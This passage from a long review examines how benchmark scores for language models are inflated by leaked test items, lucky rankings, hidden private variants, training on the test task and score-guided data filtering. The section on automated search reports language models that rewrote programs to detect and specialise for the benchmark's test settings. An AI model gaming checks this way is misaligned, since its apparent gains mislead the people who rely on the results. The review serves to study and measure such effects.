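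Leaked items also raise scores more on tests that the model finds difficult. Memorizing a tenth of the test adds eight points for a model that solves only 20% of new items, compared with half a point for one that solves 95%. Developers of leading models increasingly rely on benchmarks that their models can't yet solve, where leaks can add more points. A capable model may also need less of the leaked text. The small MATH models had to reproduce a long solution almost perfectly, but a model with some mathematical ability might need to remember only the key step or the final answer and could work out the rest.

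In frontier models, more copies of a leaked item will probably still increase its effect on scores, and more new text afterwards will probably still reduce it. The thresholds, such as 100 copies for MATH or five times the compute-optimal amount of clean text, are much less likely to carry over. A developer could measure the effect directly by planting a few hundred new questions in a full-scale training run and holding back a matching group for comparison. According to Wei and colleagues, the developers of the Apertus language models have already planted text in their training data to study memorization.

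## Score-guided selection among language models, 2025 to 2026

The 2019 studies found that choosing models by their test scores did little harm among image classifiers and Kaggle entries. Whether this holds for language models depends partly on how the selection happens. Luck can decide which of many honest entries leads a ranking. A developer can also test several private variants and publish only the best, or keep revising one system based on its scores on the same benchmark.

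By recent estimates, luck adds around a point or less to a leading score on most tests with several hundred tasks, and three to four points on tests with 50. The effect of long, repeated tuning is much less well measured.

### Tests with 30 questions and tests with 10,000

The reused CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets have 10,000 and 50,000 images, and the Kaggle study suggested 10,000 items as a minimum, but language models often take much shorter tests. For a model with a population accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the score on 30 questions is

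$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073,$$

or 7.3 points. On 10,000 questions it is 0.4 points.

Suppose ten equally good models take both tests and make independent mistakes. The best score would average about 90.5% on the short test, inflated by more than ten points, and about 80.6% on the long one. A short test can also rank a clearly better model below a worse one. A model with a population accuracy of 70% would outscore one with 80% about 15% of the time on 30 questions, but practically never on 10,000.

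### Luck at the top of a ranking

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck contributes to the leading scores on 14 language-model benchmarks. They assumed that the tasks are drawn independently from one broad source and that the set of competing models is fixed, but they allowed models to share mistakes on a task to any degree.

Their method is a version of the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the data at hand. From a benchmark with $n$ tasks, it draws $m$ tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranks all the models again on this sample. The model that comes first in the sample will usually have been lucky in the draw, so its sample score tends to exceed its score on the full benchmark. If $f_b$ is the winner in sample $b$, and $A_b$ and $A_S$ are its scores on the sample and on the full benchmark,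 the correction for first place is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} \times \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big[A_b(f_b) - A_S(f_b)\big],$$

where $B$ is the number of samples, 5,000 in the main analysis. The square root shrinks the result, because a smaller sample contains more luck than the full benchmark. The same calculation gives a correction for second place, third place and so on.

An ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark has. This works badly when several models are almost equally good, because it treats small gaps between their scores as real when they are largely chance. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, which makes those gaps matter less. Xu and colleagues proved that their correction removes most of the bias on large benchmarks if the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups. The proof also requires the number of tasks drawn, $m$, to become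 a negligible share of the total, $n$, as the benchmark grows. In practice they drew $n^{0.9}$ tasks, which is 268 out of 500, so the theorem is only a rough guide at this size.

The corrections to the leading score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The largest benchmark had only 988 tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Leading score | Correction (points) | Entries in the top group |
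|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| WildBench, varied user requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

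The top group contains the entries whose plausible ranks overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned, two entries shared the lead in February 2026. Each came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. During 2025, the top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of these rises were smaller than the 0.90 points that Xu and colleagues attribute to luck. Some of those advances may have been real, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

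To check the correction, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark in half, ranked the models on one half, and scored them on the other. The winner's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. These differences are larger than they would be for the full benchmarks, because chance affects a score more when the test is smaller.

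The correction reduces the average error much more than the error in any one score. In simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The typical error on a single leaderboard fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because no calculation can show how lucky a particular winner was.

### Meta's 27 private variants

A leaderboard shows only the entries that developers publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated private testing on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site.

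Between January and March 2025, the researchers used their own program to collect 5,864 of these contests and ask the models who they were. They found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta's variants appeared shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, and a separate leaderboard for questions about images had 16 more. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the provider behind the 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. The counts depend partly on the models' answers, which are not always reliable. For example, some of the site's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The researchers also could not identify the owners of 14 other models.

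Arena converts votes into scores, and a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of contests. For two evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues give the standard error of a score based on $n$ votes as about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. If a provider tests 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, luck alone will inflate its best score. Singh and colleagues estimate this inflation at 17.7 points, but their approximation is too high for 50 variants. The exact average is about 14 points, and about 13 for 27 variants.

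They also simulated variants that differ in quality, and the best of 20 scored about 50 points more than a single submission. (A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which does not match the main text.) LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of quality in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points for identical variants.

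Much of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. Suppose that the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{true}} = 20$ points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, and that voting noise adds $\sigma_{\text{noise}} = 6.3$. The best of 50 variants will score about 47 points above the average variant. On average, luck accounts for this share of its advantage:

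$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} \approx 0.09,$$

or about four points. The other 43 points are a real advantage with Arena's voters. LMArena therefore has a good case that choosing the best variant mostly finds a better model, at least by the standard of the site's own users.

Private testing can still distort comparisons between companies. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a provider that could privately test several models outranked a provider that submitted only one, even though the first provider's models were weaker on average. The ranking then depends on how many models each provider tests as well as how good they are. A variant chosen because Arena voters prefer it may also be no better at other tasks.

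Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site by entering the same small model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena answers that the margins of error overlap. If the published margins are the usual 95% ones, two copies of this model would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is ordinary. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so some of that difference was probably real.

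Inflation from a lucky early score shrinks after a model's release, because Arena keeps collecting votes on new prompts. If luck adds 14 points to a model's score over its first 3,000 votes, the score will still be inflated by roughly eight or nine points after 2,000 more. The earlier selection would not inflate a score based only on the new votes. LMArena said that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting private tests to, for example, three at a time.

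The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say LMArena allowed only certain providers to test many variants, and found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider can submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. The counts are consistent with both accounts.

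Each private variant also gives its provider more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such material in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result may not apply to the live site. Using this material would be training on the test task, which can raise a score without any selection.

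### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden variants would be enough to make a published lead statistically unconvincing.

Their calculation compares a provider's published model with one fixed competitor. It assumes the worst case for the provider, in which all $k$ of its variants are exactly as good as the competitor and any lead is luck. If every score has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the best variant leads by more than $x$ is

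$$\Pr(\text{lead} > x) = \mathbb{E}_G\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - G}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^{k}\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of any two variants, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $G$ is the luck that all the variants share in their comparison with the competitor. Variants that tend to miss the same questions have a high $\rho$, so each additional one adds less to the probability that a lead arises by chance. If that probability is below 5% for the published lead, the lead is still statistically significant after accounting for $k$ hidden variants.

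A lead over one competitor normally has to exceed about 1.64 standard errors to pass a one-sided 5% test. With 27 hidden variants whose leads vary independently, the threshold rises to about 2.9. Yang and Chen took the number 27 from Meta's tests on Arena and found that 27 correlated variants need the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

Yang and Chen also show how easily an auditor could choose the wrong correlation. They fine-tuned five variants of a small model and tested them on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 GSM8K arithmetic problems. When they pooled all the questions, the typical correlation between two variants' scores was 0.90. But the leaderboard they studied gives each benchmark equal weight in its average, and on that average the correlation was only 0.46. GSM8K contributes 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the chance variation in the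 average, and the variants made less similar mistakes on it.

The luck in the best variant's score is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so it is about 2.3 times as large at a correlation of 0.46 as at 0.90. One short test can therefore account for most of the luck in a combined score, even if the other tests are long. The correlation also depends on what is resampled. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation for the combined score rose to 0.92.

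Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be convincing even without hidden selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

That left three leads to test against 27 hidden variants. At a correlation of 0.56, two were no longer convincing, and the method could not handle the third because the two models were too similar. The top-ranked model's lead could survive 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on the assumed correlation. When Yang and Chen also allowed for errors in their other estimates, the limit fell to eight variants at a correlation of 0.56. On a later version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every correction they showed.

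Ordinary sampling error already leaves most claims about neighbouring ranks undecided, so hidden selection makes little difference to them. None of this shows that the providers on these leaderboards tested 27 variants, or any hidden variants.

### Repeated tuning against one benchmark

The calculations for Arena and the Open LLM Leaderboard treat the candidates as a fixed list. A developer who instead revises a system after each score can accumulate lucky gains over many rounds. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, and each revision replaces its answers to ten randomly chosen questions with new answers that are also right 80% of the time. No revision improves the model on new questions. But if the developer keeps only the revisions that raise the score, the score will be inflated by about nine points after 100 rounds. Picking the best of 100 unrelated versions, all fixed in advance,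 would inflate it by about 4.5 points.

On a test of 10,000 questions, with the same share of answers changing each time, the 100 rounds would add only about two points. These figures show how much chance could raise a score. The usual effect may differ, because real revisions often improve a model and cautious developers ignore tiny gains.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues propose a way to report scores after a program has searched for good prompts or settings. Their method, SIREN, works in four steps:

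1. The search uses its own set of questions and ends with a fixed shortlist of candidates.
2. A separate set of questions is split at random into two halves.
3. The candidates' scores on one half determine how much weight each receives, and the other half supplies the scores that go into the weighted average.
4. The method repeats this for several random splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results. A bootstrap over the questions then gives a margin of error.

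Zhang and colleagues tried this with 11 openly available models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They used two search programs, each with four limits on how much text it could process, for a total of 176 cases. They compared each reporting method with a reference value for SIREN's weighted choice. The best candidate's score exceeded this reference by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the search program. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference.

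SIREN's standard setting gives a candidate that scores five points higher than another only about 5% more weight, so the reference is close to an average over the whole shortlist. The best candidate should beat that average even without luck, so the 1.0 to 3.1 points should not be read as inflation. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance it was meant to estimate, the average error was 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods also agreed with their own targets on whether tuning had helped in 165 of the 176 cases.

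This is fairly reassuring about choosing from a short list, but it is weak evidence about long tuning on one benchmark. The search programs in these experiments had no access to the questions used to report scores, so those questions influenced only the final choice. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. Long tuning may also explain the inflated GSM8K scores of the leaderboard models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested, though leaked items could have contributed.

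### Similar models and large differences

Two conditions could keep the inflation small even on tests much shorter than those of 2019. One is that models make similar mistakes, which helped explain why ImageNet remained useful for so long. Mania and colleagues found 85% agreement among ImageNet models, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between two models' scores. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Yang and Chen found a correlation of about 0.5 between models from different providers and a median of about 0.7 within families of related models. Language models therefore seem to share mistakes about as often as the image classifiers did, although correlations varied widely between benchmarks and were lowest on GSM8K.

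Similarity between models reduces chance differences in their scores most on a short test. If two models are both 80% accurate and make independent mistakes, their scores on 30 questions will typically differ by about ten points by chance. If they are both right or both wrong on 95% of the questions, the typical difference falls to about four points, which is still large compared with the gains of one or two points that developers advertise.

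Luck also has less effect on which entry ranks first when the true differences are large. The retail and telecom tests in the table have the same number of tasks and entries, but the correction is 2.20 points for retail and 0.18 for telecom. Retail had five entries in its top group, too close to separate, while telecom had only one. Part of the contrast comes from the telecom leader's score of 98.3%, since scores near the maximum vary less by chance. Xu and colleagues also found the telecom estimate more sensitive to how they resampled the tasks. However, large differences are often missing among the leading models, which people most want to compare, and 12 of the 14 benchmarks had more than one entry in the top group.

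The 2019 finding that test-set reuse did little harm therefore applies best to long tests on which models differ clearly. On a test of 30 or 50 tasks with many close competitors, luck alone can add several points to the best score, and repeated tuning on the test could add more.

### Why leaked items pass through the corrections

The corrections estimate how much of a score comes from chance or from choosing a winner, and they treat a correct answer as evidence of ability on new items. Xu and colleagues state that their correction does not remove the bias that contamination, selective reporting, and submissions adapted to earlier scores can add. Yang and Chen also exclude variants built in response to benchmark scores and do not account for contamination.

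In the earlier example, model B has a population accuracy of 75% but scores 82.5% because it has memorized 30% of the test, so it outranks model A, which scores its true 80%. Model B has also memorized about 30% of the tasks in any random sample of the test, so it will score about 82.5% on average there too. On a 500-task benchmark, a bootstrap correction might subtract a point for luck and leave about 6.5 points of inflation.

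If the benchmark has 10,000 questions and the same share has leaked, model B's lead of 2.5 points is about 4.5 standard errors. The lead would remain statistically significant even after a correction for more than 10,000 hidden variants that assumes nothing about how similar they are. SIREN's repeated splits would not expose the leak either, because a model that has memorized 30% of the questions has memorized about 30% of each half.

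## Practices that combine or fall between the two causes

Several common ways of raising a benchmark score combine test-set leakage and test-set reuse or fall between them. Developers train on material in the style of the test, sometimes including reworded versions of its questions, and they choose training text based on the benchmark scores it produces. To judge such a practice, we need to know what information passed from the test to the model and whether the model also does better on new items.

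### Training on the test task

A language model that knows a fact may still fail a question about it. Suppose a model has never trained on any item from a four-option test. It knows the answers to half the questions but has not learned to answer with a letter, so it picks letters at random and scores 25%. Practice on other multiple-choice questions teaches it the format but nothing new about the subject. It now answers the half it knows, guesses the rest, and scores 62.5%.

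*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's task during training. Some developers do this openly by adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. Others do it indirectly when they choose a mixture of training text based on the benchmark scores of models trained on it.

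The researchers do not consider this malpractice. Predicting web text is poor preparation for answering questions, and developers have good reason to narrow the gap between the two. The researchers also doubt that anyone could reliably detect or prevent the practice. They compare it to high-altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

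The practice does distort comparisons between models that have had different amounts of preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They separated models trained before November 2023 from later ones, because technical reports began to mention such practices around then. They then fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

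where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining and $r$ is the score from guessing. Accuracy starts to rise once $\log C$ passes $c_e$, at a rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at the same computing power. It was over 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before scoring them, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining differences between the two groups were small and not statistically significant.

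They also recreated the gap by fine-tuning some older models on the task data. These models outperformed other older models by slightly more than the newer models had. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the lead.

Another experiment helps separate practice from memorization. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer the model considers the most probable continuation, without listing the options. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method, but they gained a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, which lists all the options. On MMLU, their advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options.

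Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models were better at multiple-choice questions and had probably not memorized more of MMLU. A model that had memorized only the letters of the right answers would also lose its advantage without the list, but such memorization would not explain the results on ARC and HellaSwag. The fine-tuning adjustment also supports their conclusion. It does not remove leaked items from a model's earlier training, so some of the newer models' lead should have survived if they had memorized much more of the test. This evidence is weaker because fine-tuning can also reduce a model's memory of a test, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with MATH.

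### What equal preparation did to rankings and emergence

Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models, and every Pythia model scored no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families improved with computing power in nearly the same way. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking, and the largest moves were 21 and 16 places. The apparent gain in accuracy since November 2023, for a given amount of computing power, shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

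Newer models can still be better value. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B after similar pretraining computation. The smaller model is much cheaper to run.

Equal preparation also affects claims about emergent abilities, which appear suddenly in larger models with no sign of them in smaller ones. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near 25% until pretraining reached about $10^{22}$ operations, roughly the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, scores began to rise at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, 17 times less. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of pretraining compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% afterward. Much of the apparent jump therefore occurred because small models could not yet handle the question format.

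Training on the test task does not necessarily inflate a score, because a model that has learned to answer multiple-choice questions will also do better on new questions from the same source. But people misinterpret the score if they treat it as a measure of knowledge or credit the improvement to a better model design.

The adjustment requires suitable practice data, which may not exist for a new kind of task, and enough fine-tuning to bring all the models to the same level. If a developer has a large private collection of practice problems, an outside evaluator cannot easily match it.

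### Test items in other words

Test-like exercises are hard to distinguish from the test itself, because an exercise may be a test question in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use the term "semantic duplicate" for a text that means the same, or nearly the same, as a test item. A search for matching runs of words can miss these duplicates.

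They looked for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A separate model converted test items and training texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The search covered 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data. A language model then judged the 100 closest matches to each test item.

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for 77.5% of 468 competition problems from CodeForces, and for all 257 tasks in a version of MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. Programming exercises resemble one another, and the researchers say that many duplicates may have arisen independently rather than through copying. The judging model also counted texts that matched only part of a problem as duplicates.

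The case of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, is closer to an ordinary leak. Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles were in the data for the last training stage of Olmo 3, which its developers evaluate on ZebraLogic. The score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. But the score had risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, whose data contained no copies, so other kinds of learning could also explain the later rise of 4.5 points. Even if that whole rise came from memorization, the model would have memorized only about one in ten of the copied puzzles.

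The researchers measured the effect of duplicates directly by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and testing it on both halves. The training examples included worked solutions by a stronger model. MuSR, a set of murder-mystery reasoning problems, provides the cleanest test because the search had found no duplicates of it in Olmo 3's data.

| Benchmark | Duplicates used in fine-tuning | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark, before → after |
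|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | True Detective, 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic (three kinds) | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | True Detective, 28.3% → 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | ARC-Challenge, 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic (four kinds) | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | ARC-Challenge, 50.1% → 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | HumanEval, 55.3% → 49.2% |
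| MBPP | Semantic | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval, 55.3% → 67.0% |

The difference between the model's scores on the seen and unseen halves estimates how much it gained from seeing particular items. The unseen half's improvement over the original score estimates how much the model learned about the benchmark in general. On MuSR, training on exact copies raised the score on the unseen half by about 21 points, and the seen half gained less than one point more than that. On MBPP, the unseen half gained about 2 points, and the seen half gained 14 more than that. The same kind of leak can therefore produce mostly general improvement on one benchmark and mostly memorization on another.

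Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement on unseen items shallow generalization, because it mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. The evidence for this is mixed. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which have little in common with logic puzzles. HumanEval and MBPP are the most closely matched pair, and HumanEval scores rose by almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. On MuSR, the model may have learned a good method from the stronger model's solutions, since solutions from a better teacher model produced better results. The MBPP scores are also noisy, because the two halves already differed by about six points before fine-tuning.

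The fine-tuning data in these experiments consisted entirely of duplicates. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, including 500 semantic duplicates of problems from half of MuSR. This gave four duplicates per problem, a rate they estimated from MBPP. Olmo 3 scored 66.4% on the half with duplicates and 54.4% on the unseen half, while a copy fine-tuned only on clean data scored 50.0% on the whole test. Qwen3 scored 65.6% and 52.0%, compared with 53.6% for its clean copy. Each half has only 125 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Adding duplicates at this realistic rate clearly raised scores on the duplicated problems, but Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a gain on the unseen half is weak.

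### Gains that a fresh test set misses

The GSM1k researchers tried to write problems that people could not tell apart from those in GSM8K. When two tests are this alike, general practice on that kind of problem helps equally on both. If practice adds $g$ points to a model's accuracy on every item of this kind, then apart from sampling error the comparison becomes

$$(A_S + g) - (A_{S'} + g) = A_S - A_{S'}.$$

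Comparing scores on leaked and fresh questions can hide the gain from leakage when the model improves on both. After fine-tuning on exact copies of half of MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the rest, which served as a fresh test set. Anyone who saw only these two scores would conclude that the model had hardly benefited from the leak, although its score had risen by more than 20 points.

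Detecting such gains requires a different test of the same ability. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, asked people to write 161 new Python problems, harder than those in HumanEval and MBPP and less like the exercises in popular training sets. They then added about 110,000 exercises written by language models to a model's fine-tuning data. Accuracy rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP, but did not change on the new problems. Many of the exercises closely resembled HumanEval problems, and the researchers could not tell whether this was because of a leak or because there are few ways to write a short exercise. The new test had only 161 problems, so it may also have been too small to detect a gain of a few points.

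Training on real test items can give away answers, but it can also act as practice for the task and sometimes raises scores on other benchmarks. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models, some of which the developers deliberately trained on many test sets. Those models scored about 55% on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions excluded from that material, compared with 39% for a sister model without the deliberate leak. Scores on three other excluded benchmarks changed little.

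How much this matters depends on how people use the score. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training, so that users rarely give a model an unfamiliar task. A user who needs short Python functions benefits from that approach, but someone who takes the same score as evidence of general reasoning will overestimate the model.

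### Choosing training data by benchmark score

Developers also use benchmarks to decide what to train on. *DataComp-LM*, for example, sets up a competition in which researchers filter a huge web crawl in different ways, train a model on each result with a fixed recipe, and compare the models on 53 tasks. Its baselines came from 416 experiments. For 7-billion-parameter models, MMLU accuracy ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filter.

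This score-guided selection can also let test answers into the training data. Picking one of 416 results conveys less than 9 bits, far too little to describe MMLU's answer key, which amounts to about 28,000 bits. However, the selected filter may happen to keep web pages that reveal the key, and a model trained on those pages can learn the answers directly.

Suppose two filters produce models with the same population accuracy of 60%, but the second filter keeps more leaked pages and its model memorizes 5% of the test. The earlier formula, $s(1-p)$, gives an inflation of 2 points, so the second model scores about 62%. If the models make independent mistakes on a 500-question test, the developer will prefer the second filter about 74% of the time. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the developer will prefer it almost every time. A larger test reduces the risk of choosing a model that scored well by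 luck, but in this case it makes the developer more likely to choose the contaminated data.

*Gaperon* tested whether popular filters favour benchmark items by mixing 35 questions, with answers, into almost 100,000 web documents and ranking everything with four filters. The filter used for the main *DataComp-LM* dataset placed every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only that top 5%, any leaked copies of these items become about 20 times as common in the training data. In general, the filters that helped models learn more from the same amount of text also ranked the test items higher.

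The DataComp-LM filter learned to recognise model-written instructions and answers, along with popular posts from a forum where people explain things simply. These texts look like quiz pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that researchers chose those examples after repeatedly testing candidates against benchmarks. Choosing examples by benchmark score may therefore have unintentionally favoured a filter that collects test items.

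OLMo's training data fits this account. *Gaperon* reports exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in the data for OLMo-2, which used the DataComp-LM filter, and for 1% in the data for OLMo-1, which used a different filter. The matches cover only the question, and some questions are so generic that a match means little. OLMo-2 did 6.2 points better on the matched questions than on the others, but so did one of the Gaperon models. The matched questions may be easier, or copies of them may be common across the web.

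Retraining experiments suggest that leaks explain little of the improvement from better filters. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with any of 303,139 benchmark items, about 0.13% of the collection, then filtered and trained again. The filter still beat random selection. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) also removed 13-word matches and found that its filter kept its advantage, although English scores fell slightly with and without the filter. These results count against verbatim leaks as the main cause. But the 13-word rule misses reworded copies, so the first paper's claim to have ruled out contamination is too strong.

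Most of the gain probably comes from practice on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that datasets with a reputation for quality may largely be those that contain more text resembling benchmark tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a method for selecting such text deliberately. It ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark training examples, after removing text that overlaps with the main test sets. Models trained on the highest-ranked documents reached a given average score with less than half the computing power required with the DataComp-LM data, but they were weaker on a broader range of tasks. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten benchmarks.

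Contamination can also lead developers to release a worse model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) points out that Nemotron's developers use the same benchmarks to monitor training and to choose between saved versions of a model. A version that has memorized more of the test may be chosen even though another would do better on new items. The developers therefore checked their fine-tuning data against 30 benchmarks and removed severely contaminated examples. Their automated judge counts copies, paraphrases and leaked answers or methods as contamination, but not examples that merely share a benchmark's style. In trials with artificial contamination, it detected about 80% to 90% of the contaminated examples.

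### Automated search guided by a benchmark

People made the choices in most of the earlier examples of score-guided selection, and their caution may have limited the damage. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied a search that runs without human tuning. A language model rewrites a short program to run faster on a graphics chip. An automatic test checks each new version on a few settings, such as particular problem sizes, and the search keeps it only if it beats the old one. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program once on a setting not used in the search.

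Three leading language models worked on 22 tasks. In 53 cases, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the settings used in the search. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the new setting. Two of the 16 were harmless, because the original program was already close to the chip's limit there. The other 14 programs, about a quarter of the apparent successes, had become too specialised.

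Most of these programs detected the benchmark's settings. Nine used carefully tuned code only for those settings. One ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the settings used in the search but only 0.90 times as fast on the new setting. The models had not been instructed to exploit the test. One model described the setting it was optimising for as "the benchmark case".

Gallego connects this behaviour to the theory of test-set reuse. If the search has received $k$ bits of feedback from $N$ randomly drawn test settings, and $B$ is the range of possible scores, then with probability $1-\beta$ the final score exceeds the program's true average by at most

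$$B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

If each of ten rounds returns one bit ("better" or "not better"), then $k = 10$. With three settings and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.33 times the range of scores, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings. The real search also returned far more than one bit per round, because it reported detailed measurements for each setting.

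Some of the information leaked through the instructions rather than through scores, with no change to any model's training data. The programs could read which setting they were running on, and three task descriptions accidentally revealed the setting reserved for the final test. Four final programs contained code for the disclosed settings and passed the final test. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, this code disappeared. One program's speed on the reserved setting, as a multiple of the original's, fell from 2.31 to 0.68.

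These results show that the modest overfitting among human researchers in 2019 is a poor guide to a search that gets detailed feedback and can write code for each test case. They do not show that 30% is a typical failure rate for automated search, because all the tests ran on one type of chip, with a single search for each combination of task and model, and a few settings are a much weaker test than thousands of questions. Adding settings from a short public list may not help, because a model can guess the list. Gallego recommends reserving settings from a range too large to enumerate.

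### A difference of degree or of kind

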